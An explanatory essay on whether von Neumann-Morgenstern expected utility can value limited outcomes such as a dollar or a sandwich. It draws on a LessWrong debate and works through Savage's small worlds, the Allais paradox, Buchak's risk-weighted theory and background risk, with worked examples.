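# Can von Neumann-Morgenstern utility value limited outcomes, such as a dollar, a sandwich or a sure trade-off?

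## What does the objection say, and what does the theorem say?

Von Neumann-Morgenstern (VNM) utility is a numerical scale of preference for choices that involve chance. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published the theory behind it in 1944, and economists and decision theorists still start from it when they ask how a consistent agent should rank gambles. The scale assigns a number to each outcome a gamble can yield. A recurring objection is that an outcome must be a complete world state, meaning a description that settles everything the agent cares about, past and future. But people usually choose between limited outcomes, such as one more dollar or a sandwich, whose descriptions leave open much that matters to them.

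A commenter on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, illustrated the objection with a choice between $1 for certain and a 10% chance of $2. The gamble pays only 20 cents on average, but $2 may be worth far more than twice as much as $1 to someone who is $2 short of the fare for the last bus home. The commenter concluded that the choice has no general solution and that the theory's completeness axiom therefore fails.

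### The theorem

A lottery is a list of mutually exclusive outcomes with probabilities that sum to one. A sure thing counts as a lottery with all its probability on one outcome. The prizes of a lottery may themselves be lotteries, in which case the agent multiplies the probabilities through and treats the result as a simple lottery. Von Neumann and Morgenstern placed four conditions on an agent's preferences over lotteries, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out in modern form:

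- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent who finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some chance mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: an agent who finds B at least as good as A still does so when there is a fixed chance, the same in both cases, of getting some third lottery C instead.

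The theorem is that preferences over lotteries satisfy all four conditions if and only if there is a function u, giving each outcome a number, such that the agent always ranks lotteries by their expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

where O₁ to Oₙ are the outcomes of lottery L and p₁ to pₙ their probabilities. Preferences come first here and numbers second. The function is a record of a ranking that the agent already has, and the agent need never have done a sum.

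*Decision Making under Risk*, a set of 2015 lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, starts the proof from a finite set of outcomes, which must include a best and a worst. Some lotteries give the best outcome with probability t and the worst with probability 1 − t. The agent likes these better as t rises, and by continuity every other lottery is exactly as good as one of them. The value of t in that equivalent mixture is the lottery's utility. Independence lets the agent replace each prize inside a lottery with its equivalent mixture of best and worst without changing the ranking. The lottery's overall chance of the best outcome is then the average of the prizes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities, which is the formula above. The utility of a prize or lottery on this scale is therefore the chance of the best outcome, with the worst as the alternative, that the agent would accept in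 exchange for it.

Setting the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1 is a convention, like the choice of zero and unit on a temperature scale. Multiplying every utility by a positive number a and adding a constant b changes every expected utility in the same way, because the probabilities sum to one, so the ranking of lotteries stays the same. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with three holidays. An agent ranks Amsterdam lowest and Cardiff highest, and is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. With Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 3/4. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok gets 4. Both scales put Bangkok three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff, and that proportion is the meaningful information.

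Critics have challenged each of the axioms. Many people think that no chance of death, however small, is worth taking for $10, which would violate continuity, although the same people would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. The objection to independence is harder to answer. In the early 1950s, the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that, in one version, use 100 numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket, and the other pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last. Many people take the sure $2,400. In the second choice, one option pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, the other pays $2,400 on 34, and both pay nothing on the rest. Many of the same people now choose the first option. If u is their utility function, the first preference means that 0.34·u($2,400) is greater than 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0), and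 the second means that it is smaller. No utility function fits both preferences, and decision theorists still disagree about whether the fault lies with the people or with the axiom.

The theorem also takes the probabilities as given. An earlier LessWrong post, *VNM expected utility theory* (Academian, 2010), adds that the agent must not care about the source of the randomness, since otherwise the proof fails. These conditions hold well enough in a casino. Elsewhere an agent has to supply the probabilities from its own beliefs, and others had to extend the theorem to cover that case.

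### Reading a number off a gamble

The dispute over limited outcomes took place under nyan_sandwich's *Pinpointing Utility*, a LessWrong post from early 2013 that tried to explain what utility numbers do and do not mean. Its running example is a wizard who can turn a person into a whale for a day, which the person would enjoy. Suppose that this person is indifferent between a normal day with a tasty sandwich added and a gamble with a 1/500 chance of a day as a whale and otherwise a normal day. The formula gives:

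u(sandwich day) = (1/500)·u(whale day) + (499/500)·u(normal day)

If the normal day has utility 0 and the sandwich day has utility 1, the whale day has utility 500. A person with these preferences can say that a day as a whale is 500 sandwiches better than a normal day.

The unit in that sentence is the difference in utility between two particular days, one with a sandwich and one without, and the 500 is the ratio of one such difference to another. The sentence does not mean that the person would swap a whale day for 500 sandwiches, which nobody could eat. The gamble also has no value until somebody specifies what happens the other 499 times. One commenter made this point about a 1/400 chance of a whale day: without a stated alternative, the chance has no expected utility, and multiplying the whale's number by 1/400 tacitly assumes that the alternative has utility zero.

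The number keeps the person's preferences consistent across gambles. Suppose that the same person is also indifferent between the sandwich and a 30% chance of sun in place of the usual rain. Then 0.3 times the utility of a sunny day equals 1, so the sunny day has a utility of 3⅓. Since 500 divided by 150 is also 3⅓, a certain sunny day must be as good as a 1/150 chance of being a whale, a comparison the person may never have considered. *Pinpointing Utility* allows the numbers only to be compared and averaged by probability, and treats any other use as a type error, like adding a length to a weight. It cites von Neumann and Morgenstern's description of utility as "that thing for which the calculus of mathematical expectations is legitimate".

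A reader of the post objected that this ignores people who dislike risk. For them, the reader argued, one would have to compare 400 guaranteed good days with one whale day and then subtract something for the discomfort of gambling. The theory has no such term because the utilities already include the person's attitude to risk. Academian's example is someone who refuses to stake $100 on a 10% chance of $1,000, even though the average payout is also $100. The refusal means that u($100) is greater than 0.1·u($1,000) + 0.9·u($0).

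When no gambles are involved, most of this structure doesn't affect what a person chooses. The square roots of 0, 1 and 500 are 0, 1 and about 22.4, which are in the same order, so a person choosing among sure things would behave identically on either set of numbers. The two sets can imply different choices when gambles are included. On the new numbers, a 1/500 chance of the whale day is worth only about 0.045, and the chance would have to be roughly 1 in 22 to match the sandwich. MIT OpenCourseWare uses the same transformation to explain why VNM utility contains more information than a ranking, and why the extra information concerns lotteries.

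### The exchange

*Pinpointing Utility* had accepted part of the objection before anyone raised it. It calls utilities "monolithic", meaning that each belongs to an entire outcome. We can't move the whale from one outcome to another and expect it to add the same utility, because the other outcome might have no oceans. Likewise, the value of one sandwich on an otherwise normal day does not determine the value of a day with two.

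The objector went further, arguing that a person can assign utility only to complex world states (called "complete" in a later comment), which is hard enough, and not to limited outcomes such as $1 or a 10% chance of $2. From this, the objector concluded that the completeness axiom fails. The objector also claimed at first that no real-valued utility could handle an immortal life. Another commenter pointed out that a discounted sum could, and by then the objector had found a similar construction, which assigns 1 to one day, 1.5 to two days, 1.75 to three days and 2 to an endless life.

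The first reply to the dollar example was that there is no rule of the form "always prefer the $1", and that this does not harm the theory. The formula supports this reply. If no money has a utility of 0 and $1 has a utility of 1, the gamble is the better choice exactly when $2 has a utility above 10. Some people in some situations will meet that condition, but most will not. The objector accepted that the example does not "break" the theory and restated the objection as one about its use. The new example, a thought experiment well known on the forum, compares fifty years of torture for one person with a speck of dust in the eye for each of an enormous number of people. Knowing the utility of 1,000 people with dust in their eyes tells us almost nothing about the utility of 1,001. Nothing determines whether the step from 49 to 50 years of torture is larger or smaller than the step from 50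 to 51, or how many dollars it is worth to avoid a speck.

Some academics also doubt completeness, but for other reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks whether an agent must be able to compare a world in which two more people learn to read with one in which two more people reach the age of sixty. The axiom holds trivially if preferences are just choices, since the agent has to pick something, but if preferences are judgements, the agent may not have formed one. Most decision theorists therefore require only that the agent could fill the gaps in its preferences without breaking any of the other requirements. The objector is worried that the words "$1" and "$2" leave out what the money is for, not that the two amounts are hard to compare in the way that literacy and long life are.

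nyan_sandwich answered that the theory was never meant to settle torture against dust specks. It rules out circular preferences and imposes some sanity on choices under uncertainty, and the content of the preferences is the agent's business. The objector agreed, blamed other people on the forum for forgetting it, and returned to the main point. Whether a day with a sandwich beats a normal day depends on the rest of the world, and with a suitable wizard offering immortality at a suitable price, so does whether a single dollar beats any gamble on two. The theory is "somewhat useful" where probabilities come in. Otherwise it amounts to putting one's options in order.

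In reply, nyan_sandwich wrote that one can have a probability distribution over world states, so that "tasty sandwich day minus normal day" refers to an expected marginal value. This is the value the sandwich adds in each possible world, including those with wizards, averaged over the worlds by their probability. nyan_sandwich then admitted that this "goes to hell" once probabilities change with new information, or once somebody actually has to find the value, and the exchange on this point ended there.

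### Four claims in one objection

The objector ran together several claims that do not stand or fall with one another.

One concerns which objects have utilities. If outcomes must be complete world states, then a sandwich can't have a utility, whatever anyone's preferences are. Academian had written something similar three years earlier, that VNM utility measures the value of outcomes and was never designed to measure the value of items. But in the same post, Academian writes utilities for $100 and $1,000 without comment.

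The claim that a good's worth varies with its context is a separate one, about people's preferences. Hungry people, for example, value a sandwich more than full people do. Someone could accept this and still hold that a sandwich has a utility, for instance as an average over contexts.

Another objection is that nobody can find the number. An agent might have definite preferences over everything and still be unable to work out what they imply for one more dust speck. *Pinpointing Utility* acknowledges this difficulty. It suggests shortcuts, such as asking whether one is indifferent in every possible world between saving n lives for certain and a 50% chance of saving twice as many, but it warns that more sweeping rules are more likely to contain an error.

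Last, the objector holds that VNM utility doesn't help with trade-offs between sure things, because without probabilities it only ranks them. A more sympathetic commenter in the thread made a similar point: under certainty an agent needs an ordering without cycles, and the utility scale is useful only when chance is involved. The post had noted that a limited supply of money or time seems to force people to quantify how much they value things even when nothing is uncertain, but it left that question for a later post.

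## Must an outcome be a complete world state?

The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem holds for any set of mutually exclusive outcomes, whether or not they are complete world states, provided that the agent's preferences over lotteries on that set satisfy the four axioms. The proof depends on how the agent ranks the lotteries and not on what the outcomes contain, so an outcome can be a cup of coffee or a full history of the universe.

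Von Neumann and Morgenstern's own example compares three drinks, none of which is a complete world state. Someone prefers tea to coffee and coffee to milk, and we want to know which preference is stronger. We can offer this person either a cup of coffee or a glass that a 50-50 chance device will fill with tea or milk. If they prefer the coffee, they place it more than halfway up from milk to tea, so their preference for coffee over milk is stronger than their preference for tea over coffee.

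Von Neumann and Morgenstern also stressed that the alternatives in a lottery are mutually exclusive, so there can be no complementarity between them, where two goods are worth more together than apart. A person who loves milk in tea will get only one or the other from the glass, so that taste does not affect the value of the gamble. If the person could get both, "tea with milk" would be a fourth outcome with its own utility.

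But this only deals with complementarity between the prizes. The objector worries about complementarity between a prize and the rest of the person's life, as with the $2 bus fare. The theorem doesn't rule this out, so the question is whether the person's preferences still satisfy the axioms when the description of an outcome leaves the rest of their life unspecified.

A limited outcome such as "$0" sometimes leaves out something a person cares about. Someone may mind getting $0 much more after turning down a sure $2,400 than after losing a long shot. No single utility for "$0" fits both cases, but they can have different utilities if "$0 after giving up a sure prize" is treated as a separate outcome.

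Describing outcomes in too much detail causes a different problem, because any circular preferences can then be made to satisfy transitivity. The economics chapter *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory* gives the example of Jack, who prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. His preferences violate transitivity, but not if "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as different outcomes. The chapter cites the philosopher John Broome's remedy, which is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them.

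The chapter's author nevertheless accepts a requirement close to the objector's. Following the economist Kenneth Arrow, the author holds that the objects of preference must include everything that matters to the agent, since otherwise preferences would change with the context. For example, the choice between coffee and beer depends on the time of day, the food and the weather, so "a preference for beer" is shorthand for a preference between complete states of the world. The author makes this point about agents with perfect knowledge, who can add the time and the weather to the description because they know them. An agent who doesn't know them can't do this and needs another method.

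### Small worlds and the grand world

The American statistician Leonard Savage, who extended expected utility to agents who supply their own probabilities, worked out how limited outcomes relate to complete ones. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, defines the world as the object a person is concerned about, and a state as a description that leaves no relevant aspect of that object undescribed. Whether a description is complete therefore depends on the world one has chosen. If the world is the only brown egg in a box of a dozen, "the brown egg is rotten" is a complete state. If the world is the whole box, the same sentence describes only one of the twelve eggs and fits 2,048 different states, because each of the other eleven may be good or rotten.

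Savage thought that, in principle, a larger world never does any harm. He considered using the entire past, present and future history of the universe for every problem, but decided against it because the idea is vague, perhaps incurably so, and because modest worlds made for a particular problem are simpler.

Savage also described an idealised person who makes only one decision, how to live, and settles in advance what to do in every contingency. Real people cannot do anything like this, and Savage thought that even a picnic or a game of chess was too much to plan this way. People instead separate small problems from the grand problem of how to live. Savage wanted to know when the answer to a small problem agrees with the answer a person would reach by solving the grand one.

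His example is Jones, who can buy a sedan or a convertible for $1,000, or keep the money and go without a car. The convertible is really an uncertain prospect with many possible results that Jones cares about, though the usual analysis treats all three options as sure enjoyments. The convertible is fragile, and worth buying only if Jones gets the long holiday he hopes for somewhere warm and scenic. If he expected illness in the family, he would buy no car, and if he feared inflation, he would be glad to own one.

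Savage defined a consequence in the small world as an act in the grand world, which leads to different final results depending on how everything else turns out. The consequence's utility is the expected utility of that act. He also suspected that a truly sure consequence is an idealisation that nobody can approximate well. If so, requiring outcomes to be complete world states would leave expected utility theory with no applications.

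The definition does not guarantee that small-world calculations come out right. Suppose that Jones thinks a dry summer and a wet summer equally likely, and that the cars would add the following utilities to his life, compared with having no car:

| | Dry summer | Wet summer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convertible | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Sedan | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The two cars are equally good as sure prizes and as prizes on a coin toss, where a ticket for either car is worth half of 2, or 1. But if a ticket wins the car only when the summer is dry, the ticket for the convertible is worth half of 3, or 1.5, while the ticket for the sedan is still worth 1. Someone who gave both cars a utility of 2 and multiplied by the probability of a dry summer would wrongly conclude that Jones should be indifferent between the tickets.

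Savage's condition excludes such cases. For any two prizes and any event on which a ticket might depend, the expected difference in utility between the prizes must be the same given the event as it is overall:

E(f − g | B) = E(f − g)

Here f and g are the prizes and B is the event. The coin toss satisfies the condition because the convertible is worth 2 more than no car whichever way the coin lands. A dry summer violates it because the convertible is then worth 3 more than no car.

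Savage called a small world a microcosm if it satisfies all his postulates and its probabilities and utilities match those of the grand world. A pseudo-microcosm satisfies the postulates but may not match the grand world. If the only prizes are the convertible and no car, Jones's choices among tickets need not break any postulate. A ticket for the convertible is worth 1.5 if it pays out in a dry summer and 0.5 if it pays out in a wet one. Anyone who inferred Jones's beliefs from these choices would conclude that he gives a dry summer a probability of 3/4, when he actually gives it 1/2. Savage found, to his surprise, that the averaged utilities in a pseudo-microcosm are always correct and only the probabilities can be wrong. Here the convertible's averaged utility is 2, and 3/4 times 2 gives the dry-summer ticket's value of 1.5. Adding the sedan exposes the problem, because Jones would prefer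 the convertible given a dry summer but rank the two cars equally overall, which breaks one of the postulates.

Savage was not satisfied with his condition because he saw no way to check it without taking the grand world far too seriously, since checking it means comparing expected values across everything that might happen. The condition would hold if two materially different prizes each kept a constant value across all states of the grand world, but he admitted that using the idea of such a prize also means taking the grand world seriously. He felt there was little danger of being fooled by a pseudo-microcosm, but he thought the lack of a usable criterion was a reason for caution.

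He was more confident about lotteries in the ordinary sense. When somebody draws numbered tickets from a drum, the numbers affect an ordinary person's life only through the rules of the lottery, so the value of $1,000 or a car does not depend on which numbers are drawn. The same is true of the objector's 10% chance of $2 if a random device settles it, because its result gives no information about whether the person needs bus fare.

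### Merging outcomes

Jones can put one number on the sedan because of a property of expected utility called partition invariance. If we group several fine outcomes into a coarse one and value the coarse outcome at their average, the lottery keeps its value. The proof takes two lines. Let a group M contain outcomes with utilities u₁ to uₖ and probabilities p₁ to pₖ, and let P be the sum of those probabilities:

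u(M) = (p₁·u₁ + … + pₖ·uₖ) / P

P·u(M) = p₁·u₁ + … + pₖ·uₖ

The right-hand side of the second line is what the separate outcomes contributed to expected utility before the merger, so the total has not changed.

A lottery with three equally likely outcomes, whose utilities are 0, 1 and 2, has an expected utility of 1. If we merge the lower two, the new outcome has a probability of 2/3 and a utility of 0.5. The expected utility, 2/3 × 0.5 + 1/3 × 2, is still 1. The agent could split or merge outcomes indefinitely without changing the result.

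The weights in the average are the probabilities of the fine outcomes given that one of them occurs. In a lottery where the outcome worth 0 is three times as likely as the outcome worth 1, merging the two gives 0.25, and using the earlier 0.5 would be a mistake. The convertible example contains the same mistake, because its average of 2 gives equal weight to dry and wet summers. A limited outcome can therefore have a utility that varies from one lottery to another.

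The averaging rule can also serve as a starting point. *Risk*, a chapter of course notes on decision theory, takes the rule from Richard Jeffrey, who based a theory of utility for propositions on it. The chapter uses the rule to prove that an act's utility equals its expected utility, provided that the states are independent of the acts.

### A theory that does need final outcomes

Not every theory of choice under risk permits this kind of merging. The philosopher Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality* (2013) proposes risk-weighted expected utility, which is meant to accommodate people with the Allais preferences. To value a gamble, an agent starts with the utility of its worst outcome and adds a weighted gain in utility for each step up to a better outcome. Ordinary expected utility weights each gain by the probability of doing at least that well. Buchak first applies a risk function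 r to this probability, and her running example of a cautious agent has r(p) = p². With this function, the value of a gamble equals the expected utility of the worse of two independent draws from it.

The three-outcome lottery now has a value of (2/3)² × 1 + (1/3)² × 1, which is 5/9. To merge the lower two outcomes, we replace them with the risk-weighted value of an even chance of 0 or 1, which is (1/2)², or 1/4. The merged lottery gives at least 1/4 for certain and a 1/3 chance of rising from there to 2, so its value is 1/4 + (1/3)² × 7/4, which is 4/9 rather than 5/9. Using the ordinary average of 0.5 for the merged outcome gives 2/3, which doesn't match 5/9 either.

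Merging outcomes changes the result because it makes the worst outcome less bad but more probable, and Buchak's theory is designed to respond to such differences. She accepts that an agent must apply the theory to final outcomes, whose value does not depend on any further assumptions about the world. Her theory therefore requires outcomes to be complete world states.

In *No escape from Allais*, Thoma and Weisberg (2019) continue an argument that this requirement undermines the theory's main selling point. They use a version of the Allais choices with larger prizes. Option A pays $1 million for certain, while B has a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Option C is a 10% chance of $5 million, and D is an 11% chance of $1 million. Many people prefer A to B and C to D. The theory fits these preferences if $0, $1 million and $5 million have utilities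 of 0, 1 and 2, because the squared risk function then gives A a value of 1, B 0.9901, C 0.02 and D 0.0121.

But $1 million, like Jones's sedan, is not a final outcome, because the winner may still fall ill or lose the money in a lawsuit. In their earlier work, Thoma and Weisberg replaced each prize with a bell curve of possible lives centred on the prize's utility, with a standard deviation of 0.2. On that scale, life with the million almost certainly goes better than the person would have expected without it. Yet the background risk lowers the value of A by 0.113, to about 0.887, and that of B by only 0.090, to about 0.900, reversing A's narrow lead. The agent now prefers B to A, while still preferring C to D. Ordinary expected utility would recommend the same preferences with the same utilities.

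Other settings can restore the Allais pattern. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the exponent in the risk function can be from 2.05 to almost 2.9. At 0.19 it has to be between 2.5 and 2.6, and at 0.2 the search found no value that works. An exponent of 2 is already extreme, because a person with that exponent and utility linear in money would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or winning $299. The calculations don't refute the theory, since they cover only one family of risk functions and one way of adding background risk. But they suggest that the theory needs rather special assumptions to explain a very common preference.

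One way out is to let the agent decide where outcomes end. The philosopher Edward McClennen argued in 1990 that anyone who evaluates risks has to stop somewhere, and that the agent chooses a horizon and ignores whatever lies beyond it. The million would then be a sure thing because any remaining risks lie beyond the horizon. Thoma and Weisberg answer that in other choices the same agent will care about the interest on the million, or about a disease that would prevent them from enjoying it. The agent's ultimate values would then have to change with the framing of each choice, which Thoma and Weisberg expect most decision theorists to reject. They add that people who need a simplified problem would do better to apply ordinary expected utility to it. Buchak herself notes that, given some plausible assumptions, her theory and the ordinary one lead to nearly the same choices when outcomes are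 final.

In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) defended her treatment of the Allais preferences, but the 2019 paper finds technical and philosophical problems with both replies. An expected utility maximiser can adopt McClennen's horizon without such problems, provided that each black box is assigned the right average utility. But this depends on the independence axiom, which makes the value of a lottery linear in the probabilities, so someone who rejects independence because of the Allais choices may also have to give up this reply to the objector.

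### Does completeness fail?

The objector's dollar example does not show that an outcome must be a complete world state. A person who takes the dollar on most days, but the gamble when stranded at the bus stop, has a preference on each of those days, so no preference is missing. Completeness doesn't require the ranking to stay the same when the person's circumstances change.

Uncertainty about the context doesn't create a gap in preferences either. The person who had no preference between drinks described only as "coffee" and "beer" could still be offered two vouchers, one for each drink, to use at a time somebody else will pick. They could then consider how likely that time is to be breakfast or a hot afternoon, and prefer one voucher on balance.

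Real incompleteness would mean that the agent neither prefers one of two options nor is indifferent between them, even with the background settled. Savage's test helps to distinguish this from indifference. If someone is indifferent between two acts, adding an arbitrarily small bonus to one should make them prefer it. (Savage found the test imperfect, because it assumes that the tester already knows what counts as a small bonus.) If the bonus makes no difference, the person is not indifferent, and no utility function can represent the attitude, because the original option and the improved one would both need the same utility as the alternative, although the improved one needs a higher utility than the original.

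A later LessWrong thread, *Why Universal Comparability of Utility?*, contains a better candidate for such a gap than the dollar. The original poster could not compare a world in which the only food is peach ice cream with a world in which Shakespeare never existed, all else being equal. One commenter suggested treating an inability to decide as indifference, but the poster objected that this leads to contradictions when combined with transitivity, for the reason just given. Another commenter had no trouble with the comparison and would give up Shakespeare, because he is only one writer and the other world lacks almost all foods.

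These are comparisons between whole worlds, so describing outcomes completely does not prevent gaps in an agent's preferences. It makes the completeness axiom harder to satisfy, because the agent must be able to rank every possible world against every other. As a commenter in the thread pointed out, one can instead apply the theorem to a restricted set of lotteries, such as lotteries over flavours of ice cream, and get a utility function that is valid only for that set. An agent is more likely to have complete preferences over flavours than over universes, so completeness is a reason to prefer limited outcomes, contrary to the objector's argument.

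Gaps can also come from the agent's beliefs. Drechsler (2012), in *Rationality, decisions and large worlds*, identifies three kinds of uncertainty that do not fit Savage's small worlds. The agent may be unable to settle on unique probabilities, may not know which consequence an act has in a given state, or may have an incomplete list of states. Savage handled ignorance about consequences by dividing the states more finely. In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and must decide whether to add a sixth that may be rotten. If the cook doesn't know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, there are four states instead of two, because the sixth egg may be good or rotten and a rotten egg may or may not spoil the rest.

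This answer works if the cook can list the possibilities and assign probabilities to them. Someone who cannot give any probability to being stranded at a bus stop cannot average the value of $2 across the possibilities. Such a person might have no preference between the dollar and the gamble, but the cause would be the missing probability, not the short description.

### How small must the world be?

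In *Making decisions in large worlds*, the economist Ken Binmore argues that Bayesian decision theory, which combines expected utility with personal probabilities that the agent revises as evidence arrives, is valid only in small worlds, where there are no unforeseeable possibilities. He explains the distinction with two proverbs that Savage had contrasted: you can always look before you leap in a small world, but in a large one you cannot cross some bridges until you come to them.

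His reason is that the axioms only make an agent's choices consistent with one another, and consistent choices may still rest on inaccurate beliefs. In a small world, consistency is a sign of careful thought, because the agent can imagine each piece of evidence that might arrive, ask what they would believe after seeing it, and adjust these judgements until they agree. Savage did something similar when he changed his answers to the Allais paradox after Allais pointed out that they were inconsistent. In a large world, nobody can complete this process. An event the agent never considered may be a good reason to start again, and the earlier consistency is no reason to keep the old probabilities.

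Binmore emphasizes Savage's remark that it would be "utterly ridiculous" to take looking before you leap to its extreme. Savage was talking about planning an entire life in minute detail, and he didn't say in that passage that the theory is invalid outside small worlds. But he did say that any claim to realism in his book depends on small decisions that reproduce the mechanism of the grand one. That is fairly close to Binmore's position and nearly the opposite of the objector's. If Binmore is right, the theory suits problems like a bet for lunch money and is least trustworthy when the outcomes are complete world states.

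Savage could not give general criteria for deciding what to leave out of the small world. He thought the choice might be a matter of judgement and experience, although he observed that people largely agree about it in practice. His condition on prizes does give some guidance. Jones can leave the weather out of his calculation when a drum decides who wins the convertible, but he has to include it when the prize depends on a dry summer.

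## What is one more dollar worth when its use is uncertain?

To calculate the expected marginal value that nyan_sandwich had in mind, we start with the possible backgrounds, where a background is everything relevant to the agent that the word "sandwich" leaves open. In each background, we subtract the utility of going without the sandwich from the utility of having it. We then weight each difference by the probability of its background and add up the results:

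EMV = π₁·[U(sandwich, b₁) − U(no sandwich, b₁)] + … + πₙ·[U(sandwich, bₙ) − U(no sandwich, bₙ)]

Here b₁ to bₙ are the backgrounds and π₁ to πₙ their probabilities. Suppose that someone is deciding whether to pack a sandwich for tomorrow and doesn't know what lunchtime will be like:

| Background | Probability | Utility without | Utility with | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry | 0.6 | 10 | 15 | 5 |
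| Already fed by a colleague | 0.3 | 14 | 15 | 1 |
| Ill | 0.1 | 2 | −1 | −3 |

The expected marginal value is 0.6 × 5 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 3, which is 3. This is the right number to use for deciding today, even though the sandwich doesn't add 3 in any of the three cases.

The differences in the last column need a common unit, which only gambles across backgrounds can supply. If this person has a 1/6 chance of being hungry and a 5/6 chance of being fed by a colleague, they should be indifferent between a sandwich voucher that works only if they are hungry and one that works only if they are fed, because 1/6 × 5 equals 5/6 × 1. If someone could rank sandwich against no sandwich within each background but could not compare such vouchers, the differences would have no common unit and could not be averaged.

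### The wizard's price

The objector imagined a wizard who sells immortality. If the wizard charges $1, a person should take a sure $1 over any chance of $2 short of certainty, but if the wizard charges $2, the person should take any chance of $2 over a sure $1.

Now suppose the person doesn't know the wizard's price for immortality, which is $1 with probability q and $2 otherwise. They have no money, and money has no other use. Immortality has a utility of 1 and anything else has a utility of 0.

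| Money | Price is $1 (probability q) | Price is $2 (probability 1 − q) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $1 | 1 | 0 | q |
| $2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A 10% chance of $2 is worth 0.1, so the dollar is better exactly when q is greater than 0.1. In the objector's two extreme cases, the dollar either is worth 1 and beats any uncertain chance of $2 (q = 1) or is worth nothing and loses to any chance of $2 (q = 0). In between, the person doesn't know which of the two worlds they are in, but they still prefer either the dollar or the 10% chance of $2, unless q is exactly 0.1 and they are indifferent.

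The first dollar adds q and the second adds 1 − q, so the person's attitude to monetary gambles depends on their beliefs about the price. If q is 0.3, they would rather toss a coin for $2 than take a sure dollar, because the toss is worth 0.5 and the dollar 0.3. If q is 0.8, they would take the dollar. An observer might call the first person a gambler and the second cautious, although both want the same thing equally.

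Averaging utilities is different from calculating the utility in average circumstances. If q is 1/2, the average price is $1.50, and at that price a single dollar buys nothing. A person who planned for the average price would value the first dollar at 0, even though its expected marginal value is 1/2.

Averaging can also smooth out very uneven values. If the price is equally likely to be any whole number of dollars from 1 to 100, having x dollars is worth x/100, the chance that x covers the price. At any given price, only the dollar that completes the payment adds value, but before the price is known, each of the 100 dollars adds 1/100.

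The person may not be able to settle on a single q. *The Shape of Incomplete Preferences* (Nau, 2006) describes models that replace the single probability distribution with a set of distributions. The agent weakly prefers one option to another only if the first has at least as high an expected utility under every distribution in the set. Somebody who can say only that q lies between 0.2 and 0.6 still prefers the dollar to the 10% chance of $2. If their range is 0.05 to 0.3, their belief about the wizard is too vague for them to rank the two options, so completeness fails.

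### When the background is independent of the lottery

The wizard example follows from a general result. Let x be a limited outcome, such as an amount of money, and let b be the background. Suppose that the background has the same probabilities π(b) whichever lottery the agent chooses and whatever the lottery yields. Define v(x) as the average utility of x across backgrounds:

v(x) = Σ_b π(b)·U(x, b)

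Then v is a genuine VNM utility for the limited outcome. To prove this, take any lottery that yields x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ. Because the background is independent of the lottery, the chance of getting xᵢ in background b is pᵢ·π(b). The lottery's expected utility is therefore

Σᵢ Σ_b pᵢ·π(b)·U(xᵢ, b) = Σᵢ pᵢ·[Σ_b π(b)·U(xᵢ, b)] = Σᵢ pᵢ·v(xᵢ)

The left expression uses the full description of every outcome, and the right one uses only the amounts. They are equal for every lottery, so they rank lotteries the same way. An agent whose preferences have this form therefore satisfies all four axioms, including completeness, for lotteries over money alone. The expected marginal value of moving from x to y is v(y) − v(x), because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages.

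An agent can use v without listing the backgrounds. If the person in the wizard example is indifferent between $1 and a 30% chance of $2, then v($1) is 0.3 on a scale where v($0) is 0 and v($2) is 1. But v depends on the agent's present beliefs, so evidence that changes q will also change v.

Although v mixes beliefs with tastes, the utilities we started with may do so too. Immortality is itself a limited outcome, since an endless life can go well or badly, and the 1 in the table is an average over the ways it might go. If we refused to call such averages utilities because they depend on beliefs, we would also have to reject Savage's treatment of Jones's car.

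The assumption of independence fails if the result of the lottery carries information about the background, or if entering the lottery changes the background. For example, if the wizard always charges gamblers $2, a coin toss for $1 is worth nothing to a person who would otherwise have valued it at half of q.

### Background risk in economics

Economists use the same construction for people whose wealth is already uncertain when they are offered a gamble, and call this existing uncertainty background risk. Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2020), in *Background Risk and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, point out that a person with uncertain wealth W who considers an independent bet X is choosing between W and W + X. This affects whether it makes sense to turn down small favourable bets.

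Franke, Schlesinger and Stapleton (2002), in *Multiplicative Background Risk*, call v the derived utility function. A person with utility U and an independent background risk makes the same decisions as a person with utility v and no background risk. They credit Romer, Kihlstrom and Williams (1981), in *Risk Aversion with Random Initial Wealth*, with the version in which the two risks are added together.

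The derived function can be more cautious than the original. A person who has $100, and whose utility is the square root of their wealth, is indifferent to a coin toss that wins $21 or loses $19, because the square roots of 121 and 81 are 11 and 9, which average 10. Now suppose they must decide whether to take this bet before a separate coin toss sets their other wealth at $175 or $25. Without the bet, their expected utility is about 9.11. With it, they face four equally likely levels of wealth, $196, $156, $46 and $6, and their expected utility is about 8.93. They now refuse the bet, and the prize would have to rise from $21 to about $28 to make them indifferent.

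Gollier and Pratt (1996) call this pattern risk vulnerability and propose it as a natural restriction on utility functions. Under it, a background risk that is unfavourable on average makes a risk-averse person more averse to every other independent risk. Such a background risk can also never make an undesirable gamble desirable, and it reduces the person's demand for risky investments. The VNM axioms alone do not guarantee risk vulnerability.

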